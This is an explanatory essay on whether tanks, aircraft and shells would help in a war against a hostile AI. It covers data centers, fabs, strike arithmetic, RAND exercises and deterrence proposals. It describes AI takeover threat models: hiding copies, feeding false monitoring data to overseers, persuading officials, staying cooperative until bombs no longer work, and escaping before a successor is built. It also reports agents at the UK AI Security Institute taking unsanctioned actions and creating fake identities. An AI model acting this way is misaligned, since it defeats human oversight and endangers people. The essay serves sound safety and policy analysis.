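# Whether tanks, aircraft and shells would matter in a war against a hostile AI

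## What a war against a hostile AI would be fought over

A hostile AI is an AI system, or many copies of one, that acts against human control and tries to defeat human resistance. Nobody has fought a war against one, and people who plan for the possibility mostly work with a wider category, loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) defines this as situations where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic consequences. Most such situations would not look like a war. If a program keeps placing orders after its operator tells it to stop, the operator has lost control of it, but nobody would respond with military force. War is the extreme case, in which the system resists and people have to use force. The question is whether tanks,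 artillery, bombers and armed drones, which armies already own in quantity, would help in that case.

Whether tanks, aircraft and shells would matter in a war against a hostile AI depends on what they could hit, since an AI system is only partly physical.

### What an AI system physically is

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers work through huge amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. RAND, an American research organization, defines weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. They are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. In 2023, VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* put the file for Anthropic's model Claude at about a terabyte. That figure is old, but it gives the scale. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, and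 a ten-gigabit connection running at full speed can send it in under fifteen minutes.

The file does nothing until a computer runs the model. The computer loads the weights into the memory of its chips, and the chips do the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Here, a "copy" means one running instance of the model, and many copies can run at once from the same weights.

The number of copies of an AI that could run at once depends on the hardware. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky assumed that training a human-level system would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. On those assumptions, the computing power used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year each. Both inputs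 are guesses about a future system, so the total is unreliable, but the claim that making a model takes far more computing than running it is better supported. This matters to anyone trying to find a hostile AI because, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), the sites that could run a system are smaller, less visible and more numerous than the sites that could have produced it.

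The large sites are data centers, which are buildings full of computers with the power and cooling they need. Nearly all the electricity that goes into the chips comes out as heat, so the computers depend on pumps, chillers and fans. Transformers stand outside, usually with backup generators nearby. As Vox has pointed out, the big commercial models already run in several data centers at once, so even an obedient AI isn't confined to one site.

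The data center depends on a long supply chain. Power stations and transmission lines supply its electricity. Its chips come from factories called fabs, which need very pure water, special chemicals, steady power and machines that only a few firms can build. Chips also fail, so an AI that meant to last for decades, or to grow, would need more of them. People work at every step, including technicians who replace dead parts, line crews, miners and truck drivers. An AI that had turned on humanity would have to keep those people working through pay, threats or deceit, or replace them with robots.

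### What a weapon needs before it is any use

Conventional munitions are non-nuclear shells, bombs, missiles and armed drones that do damage by blast, fragments or impact. Blast is a pressure wave that knocks down walls. Fragments are pieces of metal that cut through people, cables, pipes and thin steel. Impact lets solid projectiles pierce armor and heavy bombs break through concrete before they explode. All three damage physical objects in a particular place, so these weapons can destroy a file only by destroying every drive that holds a copy.

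A kinetic strike is an attack that does physical damage, as opposed to a cyberattack. A precision strike uses guided weapons against a target whose position the attacker knows.

Meeting that last condition takes most of the work. Soldiers use the phrase "kill chain" for the steps from finding and identifying a target to hitting it and checking the damage. Against a data center, the chain might start with satellite images, electricity records or an informant pointing to a building. Analysts would confirm that the racks there run the hostile copies rather than hold a hospital's patient records. A commander with the authority to order a strike would then do so, and a crew would launch the weapon. Afterwards, other analysts would try to work out whether the copies had stopped.

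So a strike needs a located target, a working weapon and an order, and a hostile AI could attack any of them. It could hide, corrupt the software and communications that the weapon relies on, or influence the person who gives the order. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce civilian officials who might try to shut it down, or supply false monitoring data so that nobody concludes anything is wrong. The same methods would work on a general. Checking the damage is also harder than it is with a burnt-out tank, because an analyst can't tell from a burnt-out server room whether copies of the AI are running elsewhere.

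### Three situations

Much of the disagreement about weapons comes from people picturing different wars. It helps to separate three situations and give them names.

**A reachable AI** (situation 1) runs on computers that people own and can get to. Colgan and colleagues describe a plausible case in which a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a data center. Over several weeks, the adapted system breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, while feeding the firm false logs. The model's developer cannot switch it off, but the hardware is in an identifiable building. They list six escalating responses, from closer monitoring to cutting the building off from the grid, and bombing is not among them. A military could bomb the data center or its power supply, but sending in a technician to shut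 the system down would usually work better. Munitions would matter here only if someone or something were keeping the technician out.

**A scattered AI** (situation 2) has copies on many machines, some of them unknown to the people hunting for it. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work once a system can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. For this case, Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines drastic measures that a state could in principle carry out quickly and alone: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools built to fight the rogue one. None of these is a conventional weapon. People could aim shells and bombs only at the machines they had found, including large data centers.

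**An entrenched AI** (situation 3) holds territory, with its own power, factories and robots. Karnofsky argues that if an AI's hostility became obvious while most of its copies were in a few places, humans could attack or shut down those places and drastically cut its numbers. It would therefore look for an "AI headquarters", his term for a property where it could safely run servers and build military equipment. Human allies might buy the land in their own names, or a government might make a deal with the AI. The site could be underground, and there could be several. Humans could aim bombs at almost everything such an AI relied on, including substations, fabs, robot plants and the roads between them, although by then it might have its own air defenses and missiles.

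One AI could pass through all three, or be scattered and entrenched at the same time. The order matters because force doesn't become steadily more or less useful along the way. An AI that acquires factories gives bombers more targets but also gets better at shooting back. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger, and a bombing campaign that starts late could fail for the same reason.

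### The two positions

On one view, conventional weapons would be close to useless because a clever AI would fight through networks and persuasion rather than with robots on a battlefield. It would keep its copies dispersed and stay hidden until it had already won or until people depended on it too heavily to resist. By then the weapons might not work, or the people in command of them might not know that they were at war. In 2023, BBC Science Focus asked Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, about humanity's chances against an AI that declared war. He laughed and asked whether chimpanzees could win a war against humans. The comparison is about intelligence, but humans already had hands and weapons when they pushed chimpanzees aside, while an AI would first have to find a way to act in the physical world.

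The opposing view is that an AI would depend on physical infrastructure that can be attacked. Whatever it does online, it needs electricity and chips every day, and to survive without people it would need an industrial economy run by robots. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that this infrastructure would have to grow to something like the size of the whole world economy, with chip fabs as the hardest part, and that hiding it could be difficult. Until it was built, the AI would depend on a few data centers vulnerable to airstrikes, sabotage and power cuts. The essay allows that microscopic machines that copy themselves, if they can be built, could give an AI a hidden industry that needed no human help. Without them, the AI would rely on large, fixed and fragile sites, which precision weapons are designed to hit. Some strategists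 already treat such sites as targets in a contest between states. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews the argument that great powers would attack a rival's computing and energy sites, with missiles if necessary, to keep it from building a superhuman AI first.

The first view is mostly about a scattered AI and the second mostly about an entrenched one, so the two sides are partly talking past each other, but they do disagree on four points.

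1. **Whether destroying buildings would stop the AI.** Weights are easy to copy and chips are not. The crux is how much a hostile AI could still do on whatever hardware survived.
2. **What bombing has done to such sites.** Air forces have attacked factories and power stations for generations, and in 2026 attackers struck data centers belonging to Amazon. The two sides can argue over how long such places stay out of action, and over how far an owner can protect them by hardening (concrete, burial, air defenses) or dispersal (spreading the equipment over many sites).
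3. **Whether people would still command their weapons and know where to aim them.** Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, writes as a former commander of a US Army company with attack helicopters, and holds that most American military equipment is under guard, run by people and detached from the internet. A pessimist can grant all of that and still worry about the orders and the target lists.
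4. **Which weapons would count.** A tank, a cruise missile and an air-defense interceptor do very different jobs, and a case for one is not a case for the others.

### What anyone can know about it

No war against a hostile AI has happened, so all the evidence is indirect. In 2017, Patrick Sullivan, a US Army officer, observed in War Room, the Army War College's journal, that the lack of a precedent makes the threat easy to dismiss. Without a precedent, people can also easily make confident claims in either direction.

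Some of the evidence comes from exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which players advised an imaginary US president on AI agents that had spread around the world. Exercises are good at showing what officials would want and don't have, but they can't establish what would work, because the scenario's writers decide in advance how far the AI has got. Many also feature a human enemy. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with senior German, Dutch and French officials, where the scenario had criminals exploiting a fictional AI model for cyberattacks.

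Models such as Karnofsky's calculation are only as reliable as their inputs. Human wars provide valuable data from real attacks on damage and repair times, but people ran and rebuilt the factories in those wars, so the data may not apply to factories run by an AI.

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* recounts an incident with present systems at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. During a cyber evaluation, AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent created fake identities to try to slip malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected the code. When staff noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, they ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, the developers' cyber safeguards were off,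 and the institute found no real-world harm. This was a very mild case of a reachable AI. The staff knew which machines to isolate and nothing kept them out, but people fighting a scattered or entrenched AI could not count on either advantage.

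## The case that conventional weapons fit this enemy poorly

Armies usually win by destroying the other side's forces or capturing places it must hold. Most doubts about conventional weapons arise because a hostile AI might have neither. Doubters also argue that the AI would use machines people depend on, would move too fast for generals to keep up, and could get its way by persuading people. The most ambitious of these arguments, which vary in strength, is that an opponent much cleverer than humans would never start a war that bombs could decide.

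### An enemy with no body and no capital

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes an AI with no physical form beyond a computer screen. Like a remote employee, it can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. It can also control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. A soldier would have nothing to shoot at except the computer. No single copy of the AI would need to be in charge, so there might be no leader to kill and no capital whose capture would end the war.

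In Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who set out to bring down civilization using only the internet. He argues that people would be right to worry about them, and should worry about a large population of AIs without bodies for the same reason. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks an enemy needs hands to do harm. It is weaker as an argument about weapons, because it places the enemy on a planet no missile can reach, while the AI's computers are on Earth.

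Much depends on whether the AI would need equipment that is recognizably its own. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses what a power-seeking system would want, including computing power, money, automated infrastructure and human labor. The AI could hack, buy or rent computing power as well as manufacture it. Manufacturing is slow and expensive, since a chip factory costs billions of dollars, so an AI with a choice would presumably run on other people's computers and pay for them like any other customer where it could. A commander looking for enemy territory might then find a commercial data center where the AI rents a few racks next to a bank's.

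### Machines that people own and need

Even when people found the computers, they might depend on them too much to destroy them. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, whose owners often don't know that anything is wrong. He was reacting to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He conceded that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but thought that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could have done catastrophic damage.

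The 6-to-12-month figure is one executive's worry rather than a measurement. Still, conventional weapons are very poorly suited to fighting a botnet, which could run on office computers, home routers and hospital servers in every country. An air force that bombed them would be attacking the people it was meant to protect, and it would have far too few bombs to destroy them all.

Power stations and waterworks pose a similar problem on a larger scale. If an AI broke into the control system of a city's grid, the AI and the city would be using the same electricity. An attack would have to meet the general condition Vermeer gives in discussing a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, which is that it must do more harm to the AI's ability to reach its goals than to humanity's efforts to survive. Otherwise people would wreck the communications and power they needed to keep fighting, while the AI might recover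 from backups or carry on with shielded robots.

A conventional bomb does much better by that standard than a nuclear weapon detonated in space, because it can knock out one substation and leave the rest of the country with power. The objection is therefore strong against bombing a national grid but fairly weak against bombing a single data center, unless hospitals also depend on that data center.

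### Moving faster than a military can respond

A cruise missile might reach its target in about an hour, but the steps of the kill chain before launch can take days. In that time, an AI can copy itself to computers in another building, and the missile may hit computers that the AI no longer needs.

To show how large the gap in reaction time can be, Scharre told BBC Science Focus about a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which an AI flew simulated dogfights against a human pilot. The AI won every round, partly with precise, split-second gunshots that humans cannot make. Scharre also described what some Chinese scholars call a "singularity on the battlefield", the point at which AI-driven decisions come faster than people can follow and commanders have to leave them to machines.

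Scharre expects competition between militaries to push them in that direction anyway. The remedy is much less attractive when the opponent is an AI, because officers who couldn't keep up would have to hand their weapons to a system similar to the one they were fighting and hope it stayed on their side.

But speed helps mainly with things that software can do alone. The AI in DARPA's contest flew in a simulator, and a real jet would have needed people to fuel it and load its gun. An AI can send a file across the world in minutes, but it can't pour concrete or install a transformer any faster than its cranes and trucks allow. A scattered AI could probably stay ahead of bombers for a long time, but an entrenched one would need months or years to put up buildings, which would give even a slow bureaucracy time to order an airstrike.

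### No front line

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that an AI would need people to do things for it until robots were as dexterous and common as humans, and treats this dependence as a reason to worry about persuasion. An AI that was much better than humans at changing people's minds could offer a dictator technology or political advantages in return for help. It could also push politics toward more data centers, weaker regulation and faster progress in robotics. Sometimes a very small push could be enough, as with a person already hesitating between two actions.

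*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests that a hostile AI might also gain access to weapons factories, by hacking or by persuading people, and then use the weapons to extort or attack humans.

In a struggle like this, nobody crosses a border. A technician who replaces dead drives for the AI may believe she works for an ordinary cloud company, and a legislator who votes for a new power plant may have good reasons to do so. Artillery is no use against either of them. If the AI's influence spread widely enough, people would build and guard its infrastructure, and the guards might include the army meant to fight the AI.

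This seems the strongest argument so far because it doesn't require the AI to hide its computers. They could stand in plain view behind a fence, and nobody would think of attacking them.

Conventional weapons would be useful in the example of the dictator, though. An AI with a dictator on its side has a country, with an army, a border and a capital city. Fighting that country would be a fairly conventional war, and its opponents would want all the tanks and aircraft they could get. Persuasion can keep weapons out of the conflict while it stays hidden, or while it has convinced everyone who matters. If it has convinced only some people, the result could be a war between humans in which one side takes advice from an AI.

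### A cleverer opponent might never offer a fair fight

Scharre's joke about chimpanzees going to war with humans makes a point about planning. He supported it with the example of chess, where the best grandmasters can no longer compete with the best programs. A player who faces one of these programs can be confident that he will lose, even though he can't predict which move will beat him.

Any capable AI would know that humans have bombs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that humans would probably use their power to disable or correct a misaligned system, which would give the system a reason to disempower them first. On this reasoning, an AI that was good at planning would stay cooperative, and do nothing that people would recognize as an act of war, until bombing could no longer stop it. Before then, it might spread its copies, win over commanders or invent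 better weapons. If that is right, people would never fight a war in which their bombs worked, because the AI would not start one.

The paper adds that new technology has often given some groups overwhelming advantages over others, so an AI that invented weapons quickly could make existing ones obsolete.

Much of this is plausible, but there are at least three problems with it.

Chess starts from equal positions, but humans would start this conflict with nearly all the pieces, including the power stations and the aircraft. A master who gives up enough pieces before the game can lose to an ordinary club player. Technologically superior groups in history already had workshops, ships and crews before they overwhelmed anyone, and a design for a better weapon is of no use in a fight until somebody builds it. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, objects to the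 fatalism that treats superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human intellect, as all but omnipotent, since it would still have to work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics.

The AI may also be unable to wait. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a hypothetical system, about as capable as a person, that its developers expect to use to design its successor. The AI wants its successor to share its goals, but neither it nor its developers know how to make an AI reliably hold chosen goals. If it judges building the successor too risky, its best option may be to escape early and try to survive. It would then be in open conflict with humans because it was running out of time, with no assurance that it would win. Bombs might matter a good deal against such an opponent.

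The last problem is that fear of bombs could make an AI delay its attack without anyone firing them, and the delay might not help people. They may never need the bombs if they use the time to find out what the AI is doing. But if they use it to build more data centers and robots for the AI to take over, they would have been better off fighting earlier.

### What officials asked for in RAND's exercise

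These are all arguments, but the little evidence about what people with experience of government would use in such a crisis mostly supports the doubters. In October 2025, Smith and colleagues published an exercise called Robot Insurgency. The report does not mention a conventional strike on the AI among the many things the players asked for.

RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with four groups that differed a lot. Each session lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world with roughly the same weaknesses as today's.

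| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Only the last group was made up entirely of people from government. Across the four runs, 33 of the 50 players were analysts, so the results are at least as much evidence about think tanks as about cabinets.

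In the first turn, a large cyberattack hits the United States through cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled machines that act on the physical world. Self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems malfunction. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, reports of similar attacks arrive from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

The players in every run spent much of this turn trying to work out who was behind the attack, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks.

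Some measures made sense whoever the attacker was. The players wanted to strengthen the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centers that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown. Many players thought that the government's current capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so widely.

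In all four runs the players wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Smith and colleagues record that the players brainstormed options of increasing severity, from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. The players also asked for ways to shut down selected machines without shutting down everything, which would need the cooperation of the machines' manufacturers, some of them abroad. They wanted people who could quickly capture and study copies of the AI, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need another way to communicate.

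Players discussed the military mostly in connection with other countries. They worried that China or another state would take advantage of the chaos and asked for ways to deter it. They also wanted rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. The clearest discussion of physically destroying machines concerned civilians. Players disagreed about this in the two runs that discussed public messaging, and they did not settle the question. Some thought the government might encourage people to destroy robots and similar devices that could become dangerous, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

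However, the missing airstrikes are weak evidence. The report gives the two ends of the range of counterattacks but not everything in between, so somebody may well have suggested bombing a data center. It also doesn't explain how anyone would neutralize a hijacked robot, and a gun might be a reasonable answer for a police officer facing one. The AI in the scenario was also scattered, and bombs are least useful against that kind. If most of the agents had been in five known buildings, the players might have proposed airstrikes.

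### Why Vermeer set bombing aside

Vermeer, one of the exercise's four authors, took up the problem that had stumped its players. In his November 2025 RAND paper, he asked which technical measures could stop a rogue AI in the worst case. He told Vox for *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that he had noticed people tended to "throw out these wild options" without considering whether they would work or would create as many problems as they solved.

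Vermeer considered only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States could carry out alone and quickly. He settled on an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialized AI tools, which would either starve the rogue AI of computing resources or find and delete it. In a footnote, he explains that he left out kinetic strikes on power or computing infrastructure, along with high-powered microwave weapons, because they would be difficult to scale up to global reach. He calls this analysis an initial, "cursory examination".

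Vermeer concludes that each of the three remaining options would work only under conditions that are hard to meet, even if the authorities accepted a great deal of collateral damage. He found the AI tools relatively more promising, but they are speculative, and people might lose control of them too. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread around the world, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis and, above all, prevent one. The prospects were not much clearer by September 2026. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that AI companies were already building emergency brakes, but that researchers did not yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them.

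Vermeer never assessed bombing, so the paper does not show that bombing would fail. The closest he comes is a passage on internet exchange points, the places where networks connect to one another. He writes that an attacker could target them with explosives, but that there are probably too many to destroy without international cooperation, and that traffic would be rerouted. That is a reasonable judgment about using bombs to shut down the internet, but it doesn't cover what would happen to an AI if bombs destroyed the largest data centers it ran on.

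Vermeer also seems to apply the test of global reach unevenly. He rejects kinetic strikes at the start because they don't scale, then finds that the options he kept have serious trouble with scale too. He doubts, for example, that the conditions for a successful electromagnetic pulse could all hold when the effect had to be global. If he had examined bombing at the same length, it might have looked no worse than the other options, and it would have carried less risk of starting a nuclear war. His second condition would still have been a problem, because one country couldn't bomb data centers all over the world without attacking other states.

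More important, the paper considers only an AI that has already spread worldwide or is likely to. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data center or separating one part of a network from the rest, though he says they are probably critical to an overall strategy. He also says that when people can identify specific targets and don't need a global effect, other responses, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centers or a region, would probably be better than a nuclear pulse. Bombing a substation is a crude way to cut power, but it might be the only way left if the AI or its allies held the site.

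Vermeer's assumptions about the AI are also in some tension. He assumes it is dispersed around the globe, which makes it a poor target, but also that it might be able to survive and function without human maintainers. That would require the robots and factories of an entrenched AI. Bombers could seriously harm such an AI without reaching every computer in the world, provided that enough of what it depended on stood in places they could find. Vermeer himself suggests that future work might look at kinetic strikes on key infrastructure, such as power generation.

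## The case that its data centers and factories are ideal targets

Vermeer left kinetic strikes on power generation to future work, and there is a good case for doing that work. The electricity and chips that an AI needs currently come from large, fixed buildings. A crew can attack a factory using coordinates recorded a year earlier, whereas it has to find a column of tanks first, and the column may have moved by the time the weapon arrives.

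### An AI that means to outlast people needs industry

In his essay on robotic infrastructure, Alexey Turchin starts from a problem that many stories about AI takeover skip. If an AI killed everyone while it still ran on the ordinary internet, the electricity would soon stop and the AI would shut down. Without robots, it could rule people by giving them orders, but it couldn't replace them.

Microscopic machines that copy themselves would solve the problem, and Turchin thinks an AI could have the first ones within weeks. Ordinary robot factories would take longer to build, and people could attack them before they were finished.

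Turchin then considers what an AI would have to do if neither the tiny machines nor a vastly superhuman intellect were possible. It would first take over a country, perhaps by secretly advising an elected politician or by staging a coup. Then it would have robots build more robots, many of them humanoid so that they could operate machinery made for humans. Only after that could it turn on people everywhere. He guesses that building the robots might take about a year, and thinks the AI's country would be most exposed to foreign strikes during that time.

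A year seems short. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that just moving the supply chains for American data centers to the United States would take years, even for well-funded companies working openly. An AI might organize the work better, but it would have far more to build. Turchin also expects it to build underground for safety, which would rule out solar power and presumably slow the work.

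An AI might need much less industry if it could scavenge. Rooftop solar panels last for decades, and a collapsed civilization would leave many chips behind. A few hundred robots could perhaps run on those supplies while the AI worked out a slow, simple way to make more. Human factories are complicated partly because their owners want cheap goods in huge numbers, and an AI might not care about cost. Nobody knows whether this would work, partly because nobody knows how much computing each robot would need. But scavenging depends on people having already lost, because a few hundred robots would be a weak industrial base while armies still have aircraft.

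A more serious objection is that the AI wouldn't have to hide its industry. If its robots made goods cheaply, companies would buy them and pay for more, and Turchin accepts that the robots would have to look peaceful. People would know where all the factories were and see no reason to attack them. But if people changed their minds, the factories would still be there, and a robot economy the size of today's human one could not move to avoid an attack.

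### How soon each loss would hurt

Which of these sites would be worth bombing depends on how long the war was likely to last, because some losses would affect the AI within seconds and others only after years.

| Target | When the AI would feel the loss | What would soften it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | At once | Copies running elsewhere |
| Power supply | At once, or when the backup fuel ran out | Repairs, or generators on the site |
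| Chip fabs | As existing chips wore out, or as soon as it needed more | Chips already made |
| Robot factories | Once it no longer relied on human labor | Robots already built |

A strike on a data center stops the copies of the AI running there and destroys the chips, which are slow to replace. That makes data centers the obvious first target, although a strike would achieve less if enough copies survived elsewhere.

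Cutting the power can stop a whole site without damaging the computers. People might prefer that if they hoped to use the building again, but the AI would also get everything back when the power returned. If the AI still depended on human line crews for repairs, however, many of them might refuse to work during a war against humanity. The same damage could therefore cause a much longer blackout for an AI than for a city.

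Losing its fabs could take years to weaken an AI that only needed to keep running. If, for illustration, a tenth of its chips failed each year and it couldn't replace them, it would still have 90% after one year and would take between six and seven years to lose half. A commander who needed results this month would leave the fabs alone. But an AI trying to grow, as Turchin's would be, would need new chips from the start, so losing the fabs would stop its expansion almost immediately. *America's Superintelligence Project* notes that AI chips are largely manufactured and packaged in Taiwan. That concentration would hurt both sides, because people also need chips, including for their weapons.

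Bombing robot factories would achieve little while human technicians were still replacing the AI's failed drives. Once robots had taken over that work, the factories would be the AI's only source of new workers, and losing them would limit how long everything else could run. By then, though, the AI would probably have air defenses, so there is a case for attacking earlier, when the useful targets would mostly be data centers and their power supply.

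### How few the largest sites are

Construction of the biggest AI data centers is visible from space, and their owners have to arrange for as much electricity as a city uses. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described American data centers reaching gigawatt scale, with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Chan put the combined spending planned by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft that year at $650 billion.

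Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* concludes that if a large part of the economy came to depend on a few dozen "megacampuses", defense planners would have to protect them from sabotage, cyberattacks and conventional strikes. The article is about defending data centers that people control, but if a hostile AI held them, the same few dozen sites would be targets. Most American and Chinese sites lie inside their own country's borders, which the institute thinks protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. That protection applies to foreign attacks, so a government that had lost control of a data center on its own soil could still attack it with its own aircraft.

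This is probably the best evidence for the view that bombs would matter, but it applies more to making an AI than to running one. The size of the largest sites doesn't show what share of the world's chips they hold, and a hostile AI could run on smaller ones, as Colgan and colleagues warned. Destroying the few dozen biggest campuses would badly hurt an AI that needed to train a successor or run hundreds of millions of copies, but it might have little effect on one willing to survive on less computing power.

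### The arithmetic of a strike

A simple calculation gives a sense of how many weapons a campaign would take. Every number in it is illustrative.

Let q be the probability that one weapon disables a site. If each weapon's success is independent of the others, a site survives n weapons with probability (1 − q)^n. With q = 0.6, a site survives four weapons with probability 0.4^4, or about 2.6%. Sending four weapons to each of 200 sites takes 800 weapons and leaves about five sites working on average.

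| Weapons per site | Total weapons | Sites still working, q = 0.6 | Sites still working, q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 80 | 140 |
| 2 | 400 | 32 | 98 |
| 3 | 600 | 13 | 69 |
| 4 | 800 | 5 | 48 |

The last column assumes that concrete or air defenses halve each weapon's chance of success. The attacker would then need about ten weapons per site, or 2,000 in all, to do nearly as well as 800 did before. The calculation doesn't cover whether any military has that many suitable weapons to spare.

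Leaving only five of 200 sites working would be a victory against a human economy, but a hostile AI might need only one. Four weapons per site would have about a 0.6% chance of disabling all 200. Seven per site, or 1,400 weapons, would raise that to about 72%. Disabling three dozen megacampuses would be much easier. Four weapons each would take only 144 in total and have about a 39% chance of disabling every site.

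Checking the damage between rounds would save many weapons. An attacker could send one weapon to each site, see which sites still worked, and attack only those again. Four rounds would take about 325 weapons (200, then 80, then 32, then 13) and leave five sites working, the same number as the 800 fired blindly. But each check takes time, which the AI could use to move copies of itself out of the buildings still standing, so a commander might have to choose between saving weapons and acting fast.

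The formula also assumes that weapons fail independently, which may not be true. If the AI jammed the guidance of one missile, it could probably jam the next three, and then four missiles would do no better than one. Unknown sites are a bigger problem. If the attackers knew about only 180 of the 200 sites, they could send four weapons to each of those and still leave about 25 working, including the 20 they didn't know about. More weapons could reduce the other five but not the 20. So the arithmetic is encouraging for large, known sites, but beyond a certain point, locating the unknown sites would help more than another thousand missiles.

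### People who have already proposed it

Several writers have discussed bombing data centers in earnest, but with human enemies in mind.

In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone, called for governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, cap the computing power anyone could use to train AI, and track every chip sold. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also thought nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs. In this proposal, a data center is rogue if it breaks the ban, even if the AI inside is obedient or does not exist yet.

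The main objection is that such a threat could start a nuclear war without stopping any AI. If China told the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or see its data centers bombed, Americans would almost certainly refuse, and would probably speed up their research and start hiding the computers. China would then have to back down or attack a nuclear power. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was describing how to enforce a treaty after diplomacy and sanctions had failed, and that governments back most serious laws with force. That defense is fair if the violator is small and nearly every other country has signed, but it is much less reassuring if the violator has nuclear weapons, the case that worries the critics.

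*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name copies mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be ruined. Under MAIM, a state would be deterred from an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI because it could expect rivals to sabotage the project. They would start with covert methods and cyberattacks. A passage reproduced in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* adds that if these failed, "some leaders may contemplate kinetic attacks on datacenters", on the grounds that letting one actor risk dominating or destroying the world would be worse. One reader there welcomed the candor but complained that the strategy kept presenting what its authors wanted as inevitable.

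Delaney separates his forecast from his recommendation and quantifies the forecast. He sees a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect that, he sees a 60% chance that it would attack American AI projects hard enough to delay them by at least six months. If it attacked, he sees a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance of all three. They are one analyst's judgments, but they are more useful than simply asserting that states would or wouldn't attack.

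Delaney describes an escalation from cyberattacks to hired saboteurs and assassinations, then to conventional missiles, and then to nuclear weapons. He notes that computing is currently very centralized and fairly easy to destroy. The attacked state could move its work into hardened underground data centers or train AI across many sites at once, though he thinks this would take a lot of time and money.

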